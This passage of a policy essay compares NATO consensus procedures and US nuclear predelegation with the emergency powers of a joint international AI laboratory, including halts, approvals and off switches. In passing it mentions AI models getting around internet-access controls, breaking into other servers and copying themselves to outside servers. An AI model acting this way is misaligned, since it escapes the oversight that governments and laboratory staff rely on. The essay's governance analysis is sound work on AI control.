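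A project can also gain time before anything goes wrong by requiring approval at certain steps. Luuk tested this in his simulations by adding ten steps that needed slow authorisation. In a digital field, the delays reduced a superintelligent system's speed advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because each approval takes the same time for both. Suppose a fast system needs 10 days for a project and a slow one needs 90. Ten one-day approvals raise these to 20 and 100 days, so the fast system's advantage falls from nine times to five times.

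Requiring approvals is useful for a council because it would slow a takeoff most when AI was moving fastest. But it works only if the system cannot get around the approvals, and OpenAI's models got around the controls on their internet access. It also would not slow a rival that required no approvals.

### Spending a lead

How long a project can reasonably stop depends on its *lead*, the time its nearest rival would need to catch up. A 72-hour pause uses 1.6 per cent of a six-month lead, and an 18-day review like the American one uses about 10 per cent. With that much lead, a council can examine a worrying result properly and has little reason to let an executive restart work early. If the lead were one week, the same review would let the rival overtake the project, and some members would probably demand a restart before the engineers understood the problem.

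Even with a long lead over its rivals, the project still needs somebody who can stop a model quickly. A model that is breaking into another company's servers does the same damage in the first few hours whether the nearest rival is a week or a year behind.

The lead can also shrink suddenly. If a rival's research sped up to nine times its normal pace, as in Davidson's fast scenario, it would make six months of ordinary progress in about 20 days. An 18-day review would then use up nearly all of a six-month lead. A project that expects to need a long pause would therefore do better to take it before its rivals can automate their own research. A rival that stole the project's weights might even catch up overnight, so good security also helps preserve time to deliberate.

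Members could protect the lead by agreement, for example by promising not to train frontier models outside the project, as MacAskill proposes. Such an agreement would not bind states outside the treaty, and members might not know how far behind those states were. If intelligence agencies put the lead at between three and nine months, it would be prudent to plan for three.

The council could also decide, when there is no crisis, how much of the project's lead it was willing to give up for pauses. An allowance of 30 days a year, for instance, would cover ten 72-hour pauses. The executive could order those without arguing each time about whether the lead was large enough to allow a pause. The members would decide on anything longer.

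## How fast NATO's council has acted

If the executive could order only short pauses, the members would have to decide what to do next before a pause ended. People who argue for giving the executive more power assume that governments working by consensus are too slow. NATO, the military alliance of 32 North American and European states, is a good test of this assumption because its members have taken every decision by consensus since 1949, including decisions to go to war.

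### Ambassadors in one building

NATO's founding treaty requires its council, the North Atlantic Council, to be able to "meet promptly at any time". Every member therefore keeps an ambassador and a delegation at the headquarters in Brussels. According to NATO's *North Atlantic Council (NAC)*, the ambassadors meet at least once a week. Ministers meet a few times a year and heads of government occasionally, but the council's decisions have the same force at every level. The ambassadors can therefore make an urgent decision without waiting for ministers to meet.

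This removes some of the delay in the example of the laboratory at two in the morning, where the duty officer had to reach a dozen diplomats by telephone. NATO's ambassadors still have to wait for instructions, because they cannot commit their governments without asking. They have less authority than the standing delegates proposed earlier, who could vote for a three-day halt on their own.

The Secretary General, NATO's most senior civilian official, chairs the council and looks for compromises but cannot overrule a member. Michel (2024) explains in *FOI Memo 8507*, a paper for the Swedish Defence Research Agency, that members do most of the deciding in dozens of committees and in private talks between governments before a proposal reaches the council. In the 1980s and 1990s, American, British, French and German officials met informally to discuss sensitive issues before raising them with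 other members. This annoyed Italy, so they began inviting Italian officials to some of the meetings. An AI council would probably develop a similar inner circle, since four governments can settle a question faster than twelve, and the governments left out would probably resent it.

In 1954 NATO's members resolved to keep one another better informed about international events. The American representative, John Foster Dulles, supported the resolution but argued that in a sudden emergency "it was more important to take action than to discuss the emergency", according to the record quoted in NATO's *The consultation process and Article 4*. A government with its own army can act alone if NATO is too slow, but a member of a joint AI laboratory could not unless it had its own off switch.

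### How silence becomes consent

The council never votes. When it needs a written decision and some ambassadors cannot yet give their governments' final positions, the Secretary General or a committee chair can put a draft under the silence procedure. If a member objects in writing before the deadline, which is called "breaking silence", the draft normally goes back to a committee for more negotiation. NATO does not publish the names of objectors, but governments sometimes leak them.

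Under the silence procedure, a capital that is slow to reply does not hold up the others. The procedure also makes it easier for a reluctant government to give way. The Congressional Research Service's *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure* points out that NATO does not require a government to vote in favour of a conflict, only to object if it is opposed. When NATO prepared to bomb Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999, polls showed 95 per cent of the Greek public against it. The Greek government chose not to break silence, and kept its forces out of the combat missions. In a recorded vote, it would have had to choose publicly between its voters and its allies.

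This could make a large difference in a council that works by consensus. In the earlier example, a dozen members who each had a 5 per cent chance of objecting agreed only 54 per cent of the time. If that chance fell to 2 per cent because members were less willing to break silence than to vote no, they would agree 78 per cent of the time. At the same rate, NATO's 32 members would agree only 52 per cent of the time. NATO takes thousands of decisions a year, so its members must be settling nearly all objections before the deadline starts to run.

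An AI project could use a silence procedure to extend a halt, because little harm would result if a government missed the deadline. Using one to approve a deployment would be dangerous, since a government whose officials were asleep would count as having agreed. Very short deadlines cause a similar problem even for halts. If members had one hour at night to object to a draft, whoever wrote it would in effect make the decision.

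### A day, a fortnight or no decision

Article 4 of the treaty lets any member that feels threatened ask for consultations in the council. Members did this nine times between 1949 and September 2025, and Turkey made five of the requests. The next table includes some of these cases, as well as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and two decisions from late 2026.

| Event | First step by the members | Practical action |
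|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2001: terrorist attacks on the United States | They invoke the collective defence clause within 24 hours | They agree on eight measures of assistance after 23 days |
| 10 February 2003: Turkey asks for protection against Iraq | They agree after a stand-off of several days, in a different committee | An operation starts at the end of February |
| 10 September 2025: Russian drones enter Poland | Poland asks for consultations the same day | A new air-defence operation starts two days later |
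| 19 September 2025: Russian jets enter Estonia | The council meets four days later | Consultation |
| 20 November 2026: Russian missiles fall in Poland | The council meets three days later | The military commander sends a radar aircraft |
| 23 November 2026: Poland proposes shooting down missiles over Ukraine | They have no consensus nine days later | None |

NATO's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 is the usual example of consensus working quickly. Within a day, the members invoked Article 5, the treaty's promise of collective defence, for the first time. But Article 5 does not specify what help each member must give, so the decision did not require any particular action. On 4 October, 23 days after the attacks, the members agreed to eight specific American requests, including one for NATO radar aircraft to help patrol the skies over the United States. Those 23 days include whatever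 time the American government needed to decide what to request, so they do not measure the council's speed alone.

An AI council might likewise declare an emergency on the first night but take weeks to agree on anything beyond a pause. The declaration might still be useful if the treaty gave it practical effects, such as easier voting rules.

Some of the council's fast meetings produce only statements. On 12 August 2026, the council met to discuss recent violations of Polish and Romanian airspace. Tastan Sevinc (2026) reports in *NATO condemns Russian airspace violations in Poland, Romania* that the members condemned Russia, expressed solidarity and praised the military's response. They could agree on these statements without deciding whether to do anything new.

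The operation that followed the drone incursion of September 2025 was a more substantial response. It began two days after the drones entered Poland, according to Mediafax's *Ce măsuri a luat NATO după ce țările din flancul estic*. But NATO had earlier preparations to build on. Since 2014 it had been moving forces and equipment closer to Russia, and in 2023 its members had agreed on new defence plans for each region. An AI project that had never planned for a particular emergency should not expect to respond as quickly.

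Delays can also come from the member that needs help. Turkey asked for consultations on 3 October 2012, after Syrian shells killed five civilians, but did not request Patriot air-defence missiles until 21 November. The council therefore had no deployment request to act on for those seven weeks.

### The committee without France

The council was slow in 2003 mainly because its members disagreed about Iraq, which had little to do with NATO's procedure. The United States and Britain wanted the UN to authorise force against Iraq, while France and Germany opposed this. In February, Turkey asked the council to have military staff plan Turkey's defence in case Iraq attacked. France, Germany and Belgium objected.

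After several days, Belgium and Germany accepted a compromise that moved the request to the Defence Planning Committee. France did not sit on that committee because it had left NATO's integrated military structure in 1966. The remaining members quickly agreed to prepare the plans and send assistance, including air defences. The operation began at the end of February, about two and a half weeks after Turkey's formal request. Iraq had not attacked in the meantime, so the delay did much less harm than it could have.

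NATO could not use the same solution now, because France rejoined the military structure in 2009 and the members dissolved the committee the next year. The compromise also required two of the three objectors to change their minds, so it was never a general method for avoiding a veto.

Drafters of an AI treaty could create such a committee deliberately, by excluding a government from decisions about a run on its own territory, but they would have to do so at the start. Michel observes that abolishing NATO's consensus rule would require consensus. The 2003 dispute led some US senators to propose abolishing it, and Secretary of State Colin Powell replied that no member would let others decide on its defence commitments. The Senate eventually passed a non-binding recommendation that the president raise the subject with the allies within 18 months.

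Michel also considers a milder reform, in which the council would still approve an operation by consensus but a committee of contributing states would then run it. An AI council could approve a long investigation this way and leave daily management to the states providing the engineers and computing power. This would be faster, but a government might contribute a token amount to get a seat, and states outside the committee would be paying for something they no longer controlled. Michel's other option, a qualified majority vote, would probably fail because the United States would not accept a formula under which it could be outvoted.

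### Three decisions about the same missiles

A single incident in November 2026 led to one decision within minutes and another within days, but the members could not agree on a third. Early on Friday 20 November, three Russian cruise missiles flew into Poland during an attack on Ukraine and crashed in the south-east without hurting anyone, according to Prompt Media's *NATO trimite o aeronavă AWACS în Polonia* (2026).

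Two Polish and two Swedish fighters had taken off under the orders of NATO's air operations centre at Uedem in Germany. The centre gave permission to shoot only if the pilot could identify the target, according to Proto Thema's *Επικίνδυνη κλιμάκωση*. In very bad weather, a Swedish pilot could not confirm by eye or with his aircraft's sensors what he was chasing, so he did not fire.

A council could not have decided in time whether to shoot the missiles down. One of them fell about 62 kilometres from the Ukrainian border, a distance it would have covered in under five minutes at an assumed 800 kilometres an hour. Most ambassadors would need longer than that to reach the meeting room. The members therefore have to agree in advance on the conditions for shooting a missile down.

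The pilot had advance permission but did not bring the missile down, because there was no way to tell what it was. Even on the ground, the Polish military at first mistook one of the three objects for a drone, and prosecutors corrected this two days later. The duty officer of an AI laboratory could likewise have full authority to stop a model but be unable to tell which of several models was causing the trouble. The officer's best option may be to stop them all, but a fighter pilot cannot shoot down every unidentified object, since one might be an airliner.

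The second decision concerned reinforcements. The council met on Monday 23 November, and a Polish deputy defence minister announced afterwards that NATO would provide an AWACS, an aircraft with a large radar. According to the NATO spokesperson's statement, reproduced in enikos.gr's *Στο πλευρό της Πολωνίας το NATO* (2026), the decision was made by the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, the general in charge of NATO's operations, who was also considering sending more equipment. The council, which some news reports credited with the decision, discussed the incident and expressed its support.

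At the same meeting, Poland raised a third question, whether it could shoot down missiles over Ukraine if they were heading for NATO territory. According to madata.gr's *ΝΑΤΟ*, the United States had no objection, but many European governments feared that the war would spread. According to UNN's *Rutte* (2026), Secretary General Mark Rutte told reporters on 1 December that there was no consensus. Foreign ministers discussed the proposal the next day without reaching agreement.

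Poland could reasonably complain that nine days was a long time with missiles flying nearby. But its proposal would have extended NATO's defensive operations into a war zone, which, like releasing a model, might have been impossible to reverse. Consensus let cautious governments block a step that could have drawn all of them into a war, and preventing such steps is the main reason to have a veto. They may have been wrong to block it, and anyone who thinks the missiles were the greater danger will see the delay as a failure.

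### What the supreme commander may do

In Poland's case, members delegated different amounts of authority for different acts. The supreme commander is by tradition an American general or admiral. In 2024, Michel expected members to give the commander more authority to move forces or raise their readiness, while the council kept the political decision about whether to use them. He thought these powers and the new defence plans would prevent much of the delay that Turkey suffered in 2003.

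The members then took a long time to agree on the details. Each country sets its own rules for the weapons on its territory, and some allies thought these rules slowed the response to drones. According to Știrile ProTV's *Schimbare importantă la NATO. Decizia pregătită după dronele explodate în România*, governments had been discussing how to relax the rules since at least October 2025. The supreme commander, General Alexus Grynkewich, wanted to move equipment between countries and change alert levels without asking each government for formal approval. NATO hoped to settle the matter by its summit in Ankara in July 2026.

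At the summit, the leaders agreed to turn NATO's air patrols over Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania into a full air-defence mission. LB.ua's *НАТО змінює місію повітряного патрулювання Балтії на місію протиповітряної оборони* (2026) reports that pilots may now destroy an object that poses a direct threat without further approval from national governments. Estonia's defence minister said the centre at Uedem would make these decisions. Lithuania's president said the new mandate also gave the supreme commander wider powers.

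Governments needed at least nine months to agree on powers that officers would use within minutes, even with recent experience to help them. NATO's fighters had patrolled the Baltic skies since 2004 without firing a shot, but in 2026, before the leaders changed the mission, they shot down several stray drones over Estonia and Latvia. An AI project's members might need as long to negotiate emergency powers, so waiting until after the first serious incident would be unwise.

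The Baltic rule complicates the distinction between halting and release decisions, because destroying an aircraft is irreversible and a mistake could kill people. Governments still delegated this power, but limited it to objects that pose a direct threat. Waiting for approval would usually have made it useless. The closest case in an AI project might be deleting a copy that a model had made of itself on an outside server. Deleting it might destroy evidence, but the copy could spread while staff waited for a vote. A treaty could permit such deletions while forbidding the executive to attack a rival's server, just as NATO's pilots may shoot over Estonia but not over Ukraine.

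### Kosovo and Bosnia

Before the Kosovo campaign of 1999, NATO's council also authorised the Secretary General, Javier Solana, to order air strikes on Yugoslavia. The members had already chosen the adversary and the purpose, so he mainly had to decide when to begin. His authority was far narrower than that in the emergency clause of Scher and colleagues' draft, under which the Director-General would decide what counted as a security risk.

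Governments kept much of their control after the bombing started. Greece could stay out of combat because agreeing to an operation does not oblige a member to take part. Accounts differ on how the allies chose targets, but according to Michel, the governments concerned resolved most disputes by talking directly. Critics called this arrangement "war by committee". Members of a joint AI laboratory would have less control after delegating, because they could not withdraw their share of a model that is already running the way a government can keep its own aircraft on the ground.

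During the war in Bosnia earlier in the decade, NATO aircraft could carry out air strikes only if both the UN and NATO approved, an arrangement known as the *dual key*. UN officials were often more reluctant than NATO's because Bosnian Serb forces could take UN peacekeepers hostage in revenge. Disagreement between the two organisations could therefore delay strikes even when aircraft were ready. After Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, a town the UN had declared a safe area, the UN moved its power of approval from a civilian official to a military commander. Strikes still needed both approvals, but requests went through fewer people.

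Requiring two approvals makes any action less likely. If each organisation independently approved 80 per cent of justified requests in time, both would approve only 64 per cent, while at least one would approve 96 per cent. An AI project could therefore let either of two bodies, perhaps its executive and an outside safety institute, halt a run alone, but require both to approve a model's deployment. Letting either body act alone would roughly double the number of false alarms, so it would suit short pauses better than withdrawals of deployed models.

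### Crises that only look fast

NATO's best times probably make consensus look faster than it is. NATO says negotiations are generally rapid because members consult each other regularly and often know each other's positions in advance. Governments can therefore guess which requests will fail and may never make them, so those requests don't appear in a list of response times.

Suppose the members agree about half of all crises and can respond to those in one day, but argue for ten days about the other half. The true average is 5.5 days. If governments bring every easy case to the council but only one in five of the hard ones, the recorded average falls to 2.5 days. Anyone who used that record to predict how fast the council would respond to the next crisis would be too optimistic, particularly if the crisis divided the members.

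The evidence is also somewhat biased in the other direction, because historians write about the quarrel of 2003 and ignore thousands of decisions that nobody disputed. Counting those decisions would hardly help, since most are routine and tell us little about emergencies.

The cases suggest that disagreement matters more than procedure. Under the same rule, the same ambassadors can reach a decision in a day or fail to reach one at all. Michel quotes two NATO experts who in 2010 blamed the alliance's slowness mainly on political disagreement and lack of investment. The coal ministers of 1959 also needed only three days to reject the High Authority's plan. Better procedure would help an AI council most when its members already roughly agreed.

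A new AI project would lack NATO's decades of practice, and its members might not know each other's positions on a strange result in a log. They might also suspect one another of wanting to delay a competitor. But its council would often face an easier decision than NATO's does, because agreeing to keep a laboratory idle for a few days commits a government to much less than agreeing to bomb a country. Even suspicious members might therefore accept a pause.

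NATO's times would still be too slow for many single incidents. In the earlier example, where harm becomes irreversible after 48 hours on average, a response comes too late in 39 per cent of real crises if it takes one day, 63 per cent if it takes two, and 78 per cent if it takes three. A first halt by the executive would remove most of this risk if it contained the danger.

The council would then have to meet before the halt expired. In the Estonian case, NATO's council met four days after the jets crossed the border, so a 72-hour halt would have ended. After the missiles fell in Poland on a Friday morning, it met on the Monday, when a 72-hour halt would have been about to expire or just over. A treaty with 72-hour halts should therefore require the council to meet within a day of any halt, including at weekends.

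## What nuclear predelegation shows

Even if the council met within a day of every halt, the executive would already have acted. Members therefore need some reason to expect that an official given authority in advance will stay within its limits. The most extreme evidence comes from the 1950s, when US President Dwight Eisenhower secretly authorised a few military commanders to use nuclear weapons without asking him, in case an attack killed him or left no time to ask.

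### Eisenhower's instructions

Eisenhower began in April 1956 by allowing American forces to use nuclear weapons against aircraft attacking the United States, according to *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, a note by the executive secretary of the National Security Council. On 22 May 1957 he approved a much broader authorisation, which added attacks from the sea, attacks on American forces abroad, and retaliation after a nuclear attack on the United States.

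The broader authorisation could not take effect until the Defense Department had written detailed instructions and Eisenhower had approved them, which took until late 1959. He used the time to tighten the wording. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes a June 1958 meeting at which he objected that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that a fast response might require more delegation. In November 1959 he asked the deputy secretary of defense, Thomas Gates, to meet the commanders and make sure they understood the instructions the same way.

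Commanders could act only when there was clearly no time for the president, or whoever had replaced him, to decide. They had to ensure that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation", and their authority ended as soon as they could reach the president again. *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the State Department's censored copy of the text for Strategic Air Command (the long-range bomber force), also limits nuclear use to "circumstances of grave necessity". A draft from February 1957, summarised in Wellerstein's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)* (2020), ruled out using nuclear weapons against minor attacks and required an immediate report to the president after any use.

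In September 1964 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, summarised the version then in force for President Lyndon Johnson. Bundy, in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, listed four situations:

| Situation | Must the commander try to reach the president? | What the commander may attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States from air or space | Not if the delay would make the attack impossible to stop | Military targets in the air or at sea |
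| Imminent missile attack from the sea | Not if the delay would make the attack impossible to stop | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the United States that has already happened | Yes, by every effort | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major American forces abroad or at sea | Yes, by every effort that does not endanger his command | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union |

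The commanders had the most freedom where their weapons would explode in the upper atmosphere or over the ocean. Eisenhower had thought that using nuclear weapons there, where they would hit only military forces, was much less serious than using them against a country. An AI treaty could similarly give the executive more authority over actions likely to do less harm.

### Gaps in the conditions

Officials still found cases where the wording might allow more than Eisenhower intended. When Lay reviewed a draft in 1958, he noticed that a single submarine trying to enter a major American port would count as an attack. Commanders could also assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft that attacked them came from the Soviet bloc, although Lay pointed out that it might belong to a Middle Eastern country. The draft also let a commander defending his forces strike attackers inside the Soviet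 bloc, which Lay warned could amount to retaliation if done with long-range weapons. The version that Bundy summarised had fixed this third problem.

The rule for a breakdown in communications was also risky. If the Atlantic commander lost contact with Washington, he had to use every available means to find out whether an attack had happened. Once he established that communication was impossible, he could assume that somebody had attacked the United States, according to the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*. But radios also fail for ordinary reasons. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command for the Pentagon, later wrote that the Pacific headquarters in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of every day. The memorandum's censored passages may contain further safeguards.

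Ellsberg also reported that the Pacific commander, Admiral Harry Felt, had passed similar authority down to his own subordinates, whose ships and bases often lost contact with his headquarters in Hawaii. Eisenhower had not wanted commanders to delegate further without his specific approval, according to the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents. If Ellsberg was right, the authority had probably spread further than the president intended, even though nobody had misused a weapon.

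A joint AI project could repeat both mistakes. If the treaty gave the executive extra powers whenever it could not reach the council, an ordinary network fault would activate them. And if the director-general could delegate those powers to others, members might not know who held them.

### From Kennedy to Johnson

John F. Kennedy inherited the instructions in January 1961. Bundy warned him that month that a commander who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president could start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy left the instructions in force through the Berlin and Cuban crises, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

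Three months after the Cuban crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told colleagues that predelegation was not in the American interest. He worried that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that Johnson approve an updated version. Johnson approved it, understanding that it was "basically the same" as Eisenhower's.

Johnson made a large change only in October 1968. The instructions, by then code-named Furtherance, had called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. This applied even if the attack was accidental or used conventional weapons, and whichever country had launched it (Burr 2012). Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, told Johnson, "This was dangerous." The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, agreed.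 The new version called for a limited response against the country responsible, and a non-nuclear response to a conventional attack.

Bundy's 1964 summary mentioned retaliation only against the Soviet Union. Johnson could have read it carefully and still not realised that a commander following the plans would attack China too. Limits on who may act and when are of little use if nobody checks what the action involves. An AI treaty might, for example, let the director-general "isolate the laboratory" after a theft of model weights. Before approving this, the council would want to know whether it would also disconnect the outside monitors.

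Johnson corrected the instructions more than four and a half years after he approved them. If the authority had expired every year, the president would have had to renew it four times in that period. Annual renewal might not have exposed the problem, since McNamara recommended renewal despite his doubts, but it would have given officials a chance to raise it each year.

### Four decades of secrecy

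Eisenhower wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. Dulles, the secretary of state, expected them to leak to allied governments anyway. He feared that allies would then try to restrict the use of American nuclear weapons, or even expel American forces.

During the 1964 election, the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, spoke publicly about predelegation. Johnson replied in a speech that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. Bundy privately advised him that this was inaccurate and left him open to "the charge of deception". Bundy suggested admitting that instructions existed for very specialised contingencies, but Johnson did not correct the record.

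The historian David Rosenberg mentioned the instructions in a 1983 article, perhaps the earliest published reference to them. The first official documents about them came out in March 1998, nearly 41 years after Eisenhower signed the authorisation. The government released the instructions themselves in 2001, with parts still censored, and the record of Johnson's change in 2012. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reported in 1998 that, according to some sources, elements of predelegation still existed.

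Secrecy also weakened one of the main arguments for the policy. Ellsberg pointed out that predelegation can discourage an enemy from killing the president only if the enemy knows that commanders can retaliate without him.

### Always and never

Eisenhower had two main reasons to accept these risks. Bombers, and later missiles, could arrive before anyone could find the president and explain what was happening. An enemy might also try to win a war by killing the American leadership at the start, since nobody else could order retaliation. If commanders could retaliate on their own, the enemy would gain much less by killing the president. Smith and Bowie accepted this reasoning in *Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1957), when they advised Dulles to support giving Strategic Air Command advance authority in case a nuclear attack cut it off from the president.

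The political scientist Peter Feaver calls the underlying difficulty the *always/never* problem. Nuclear weapons should always work when the president orders their use and never otherwise. Most measures that help with one aim make the other harder to achieve. Feaver told the US Senate in 2017 that predelegation could frustrate an enemy's plans for a first strike, but would increase the risk that somebody used a weapon without authority or in the confusion of battle.

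For an AI laboratory's off switch, *always* matters more than *never*, because false alarms do comparatively little harm. For deployments, it makes sense to focus mostly on *never*, even if this sometimes delays a useful release.

### Locks on the weapons

*Permissive action links* are coded locks that prevent anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. Before the United States introduced these locks, a general who commanded nuclear weapons could in practice use them without permission. Horace Wade, who served under Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, said he used to worry about this. Wade recalled that Power could launch his force under some conditions and that "he knew it".

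In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for all American nuclear weapons in Europe, where some were in the hands of allied forces. With the locks, the United States could spread its weapons among more bases without letting whoever guarded or captured them set them off. Some early locks split the code between two people. Later locks used twelve-digit codes and disabled the weapon after several wrong attempts. Ukraine's experience shows how completely locks and codes can separate possession of weapons from authority to use them. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile on its territory, but Russia controlled the codes and the command system.

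Code locks on nuclear weapons work against predelegation, because a commander who is allowed to act alone still needs the code. Many officers disliked the locks for this reason, and because a faulty one could disable a weapon in wartime. Bruce Blair, a nuclear safety expert, claimed that Strategic Air Command set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that crews would always have them. The Air Force told Congress that it had never used such a code to enable a Minuteman.

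Blair also wrote that President Clinton quietly reduced predelegation around 1993 but left the codes in military custody. If so, commanders lost the authority to use the weapons but kept some of the means. When an AI project's council withdraws an emergency power, it should also cancel the passwords and keys that go with it.

MacAskill's proposal to divide the key to an encrypted model among the founding states applies the same idea to releases. A similar lock on the off switch would be a mistake, because a duty officer who had to collect codes from six governments could not use the switch quickly.

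### The Athens guidelines

America's allies wanted to be consulted before anyone used nuclear weapons in Europe, since many of the explosions would be on their territory. *No Annihilation Without Representation*, a history of how NATO planned to decide on nuclear use, describes their dilemma. A veto would protect a government from a nuclear war it opposed. But if all fifteen members had a veto, the Soviet Union might conclude that NATO would never agree to respond.

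In early 1962 NATO's Secretary General, Dirk Stikker, proposed either weighted voting or a decision by a small group of members. The United States rejected both. Ministers instead approved a set of guidelines at their meeting in Athens, which NATO (1962) dates to 4–6 May. The amount of consultation depended on the type of attack:

| Soviet action | What the guidelines promised |
|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on NATO | Very little chance to consult |
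| Large conventional attack | An expectation that members would consult |
| A smaller or ambiguous attack that conventional forces could not hold | Consultation in the council before any decision to use nuclear weapons |

The entire promise of consultation applied only "time and circumstances permitting". A 1985 US Senate report concluded that consultation was therefore not mandatory and that the chain of command could release nuclear weapons without it.

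The guidelines also did not specify who would receive a commander's request, or whether the council would decide by majority or by consensus. Some American officials liked this vagueness because it left them free to act, but European governments and senior NATO officers were less happy with it. General Lyman Lemnitzer, NATO's supreme commander, said during an exercise in 1966 that he put such requests on the Secretary General's desk and the Secretary General handled them from there.

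NATO members tried to settle the details in 1968. They agreed to give "special weight" to the governments most affected, such as the country where a weapon would explode. NATO's staff sent every government a questionnaire about who should decide and how. The United States chose not to answer it. Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, explained in 1969 that detailed procedures could paralyse the alliance and tempt the Soviet Union to test it. The nuclear power would still make the final decision after hearing the others' views.

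This was consultation without a veto, and a host state might offer something similar to the other members of an AI project. But if the state that wants to act also judges whether there is time to consult, it can avoid consulting anyone by declaring the matter too urgent. The treaty could give that judgement to somebody else, as the European Stability Mechanism does, or set a minimum consultation period, such as two hours, for any decision that is hard to reverse.

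### What the allies knew

American officials openly told their allies that they would not consult anyone after a surprise attack on the United States, and the allies accepted this. But allied officials seem to have had only a confused idea of the instructions to American commanders. Some believed the commanders had advance authority to use nuclear weapons, while others thought NATO's council had to approve any use.

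In 1960 General Adolf Heusinger, the head of West Germany's armed forces, said that the supreme commander could not authorise nuclear weapons without the council's unanimous approval. But the commander also led American forces in Europe, and in that role he had secret instructions from Eisenhower. The instructions required him to respect any agreements with the governments on whose territory he operated. West Germany could hardly judge whether its agreements were adequate without knowing what the instructions allowed.

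The head of an international AI laboratory could be in a similar position. Suppose the host state appointed one of its own officials as director-general and privately told them to copy the project's best model to a government data centre in an emergency. The other members might study the treaty closely and still misunderstand who would control the model. A treaty should forbid the executive from accepting instructions from a single government, but members would need access to the laboratory's logs to detect violations.

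### The time a request would take

By the 1980s a request to use nuclear weapons would have come in stages. General Bernard Rogers, NATO's supreme commander, told the Senate in 1982 that he would first send an early notification to make political leaders start thinking about the question, then a warning that a request was coming, and then the request itself. The request would go to NATO headquarters, every member's defence ministry, and the United States and Britain, the two nuclear powers that took part in NATO's planning.

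The governments' views then had to travel back to Washington and London. During a 1975 exercise, American officials worried about how long it took to send the warnings and requests to the council and the capitals. *No Annihilation Without Representation* does not give the delay in hours, so the delay cannot be compared directly with the response times in the invented example. But it was serious enough that commanders sent warnings well ahead of their requests, to give governments time to deliberate.

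The exercises may have made the system look faster than it was. Military staff or junior officials usually played the political leaders, and according to an American review of a 1977 exercise, players tended to skip the complicated procedures for getting 15 nations to go to war. Commanders also had an incentive to exaggerate. A participant in a 1968 exercise saw staff officers learning to write requests that made the military situation sound desperate enough for leaders to approve them.

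An AI project's staff might exaggerate in the same way if the council approved emergency requests only when they sounded catastrophic. The council could reduce this incentive by making a short pause easy to get and by asking for the raw logs as well as the executive's summary.

### A president and a council

Eisenhower delegated his own authority to officers whom he could dismiss. A director-general would answer to a council of a dozen governments, which might disagree about whether he or she had broken the rules. The rules would also be harder to change. On 14 October 1968, Johnson heard the case for revising the instructions, and he approved the revision the next day. A council that worked by consensus could take months to do the same.

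It is also easier to establish that one person is unreachable than that a council is. Suppose that each of twelve governments has an independent 95 per cent chance of answering within half an hour at night. All twelve would answer in only 54 per cent of night-time alarms, so an executive that gained emergency powers whenever any member failed to answer would gain them in the other 46 per cent. If it gained them only when fewer than nine answered, the figure would fall to about 0.2 per cent.

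Eisenhower's nuclear instructions let commanders take the most destructive actions, such as attacking the Soviet Union, without the president's approval only if he was dead or out of contact, not if he was hesitating. The members of an AI council would usually be alive and reachable but might disagree, so letting the executive act whenever they had not reached a decision would be a much broader delegation. That may be acceptable for a three-day pause, but Eisenhower's instructions are not a precedent for letting the executive deploy a model without the council's decision.

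### How much the safety record proves

No American commander used a nuclear weapon under these instructions, which is evidence that people can hold dangerous authority for decades without abusing it. But nobody attacked the United States or cut off its president in a war, so the commanders never faced the situation Eisenhower had prepared them for.

A clean record also cannot show that the risk was acceptably low, because a rare event may not occur even over decades. Blair's research suggests that predelegation lasted at least until the late 1980s, or about thirty years. Suppose that seven commanders each had a one in a thousand chance per year of using a weapon by mistake. There would be an 81 per cent chance of thirty years without a mistake, but most people would consider the remaining 19 per cent risk far too high.

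Members of an AI project would learn more quickly how the executive uses a power to halt training. If it paused runs several times a year, they could check each time whether it had respected the time limit and reported honestly. These checks would be good evidence of how the executive handles ordinary pauses, but weaker evidence of how it would act during a takeoff, when it might have far more to gain by breaking the rules.

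### Acts that people can take back

The United States and Britain distinguished between using nuclear weapons and protecting them. American bombers based in Britain could take off in a crisis before the president and the prime minister had spoken, because their crews could still turn back. In the 1980s the supreme commander had standing authority to move cruise missiles off their bases if a nuclear attack seemed imminent. But the two leaders had to decide jointly whether to fire missiles based in Britain.

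This is close to the distinction between halting and release decisions, and it supports giving an AI executive advance authority to order halts. Pausing a run keeps the council's options open, much as moving a missile did, so the case for delegation is stronger here than it was for Eisenhower. An attacker would also have less reason to disrupt the council's communications if the staff could stop a run without the council's approval. American officials argued similarly in 1969, warning against letting an enemy paralyse NATO's response by destroying a single channel of consultation.

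The members have little reason to keep a power to halt secret. Monitoring staff may need to hide how they detect a theft, but the members can publish who may order a pause, for how long and on what grounds. The executive could then report each use of the power to all members at the same time.

The best nuclear argument for predelegating an emergency release is that Eisenhower delegated an irreversible act and nothing went wrong, and that a rival's AI-driven attack might likewise leave a project only minutes to deploy a defensive system. But advance authority to retaliate could help to deter a nuclear attack, whereas authority to deploy an untested model would probably deter very little. A nuclear explosion on American soil would also be easier to verify than a report that a rival's AI was about to attack.

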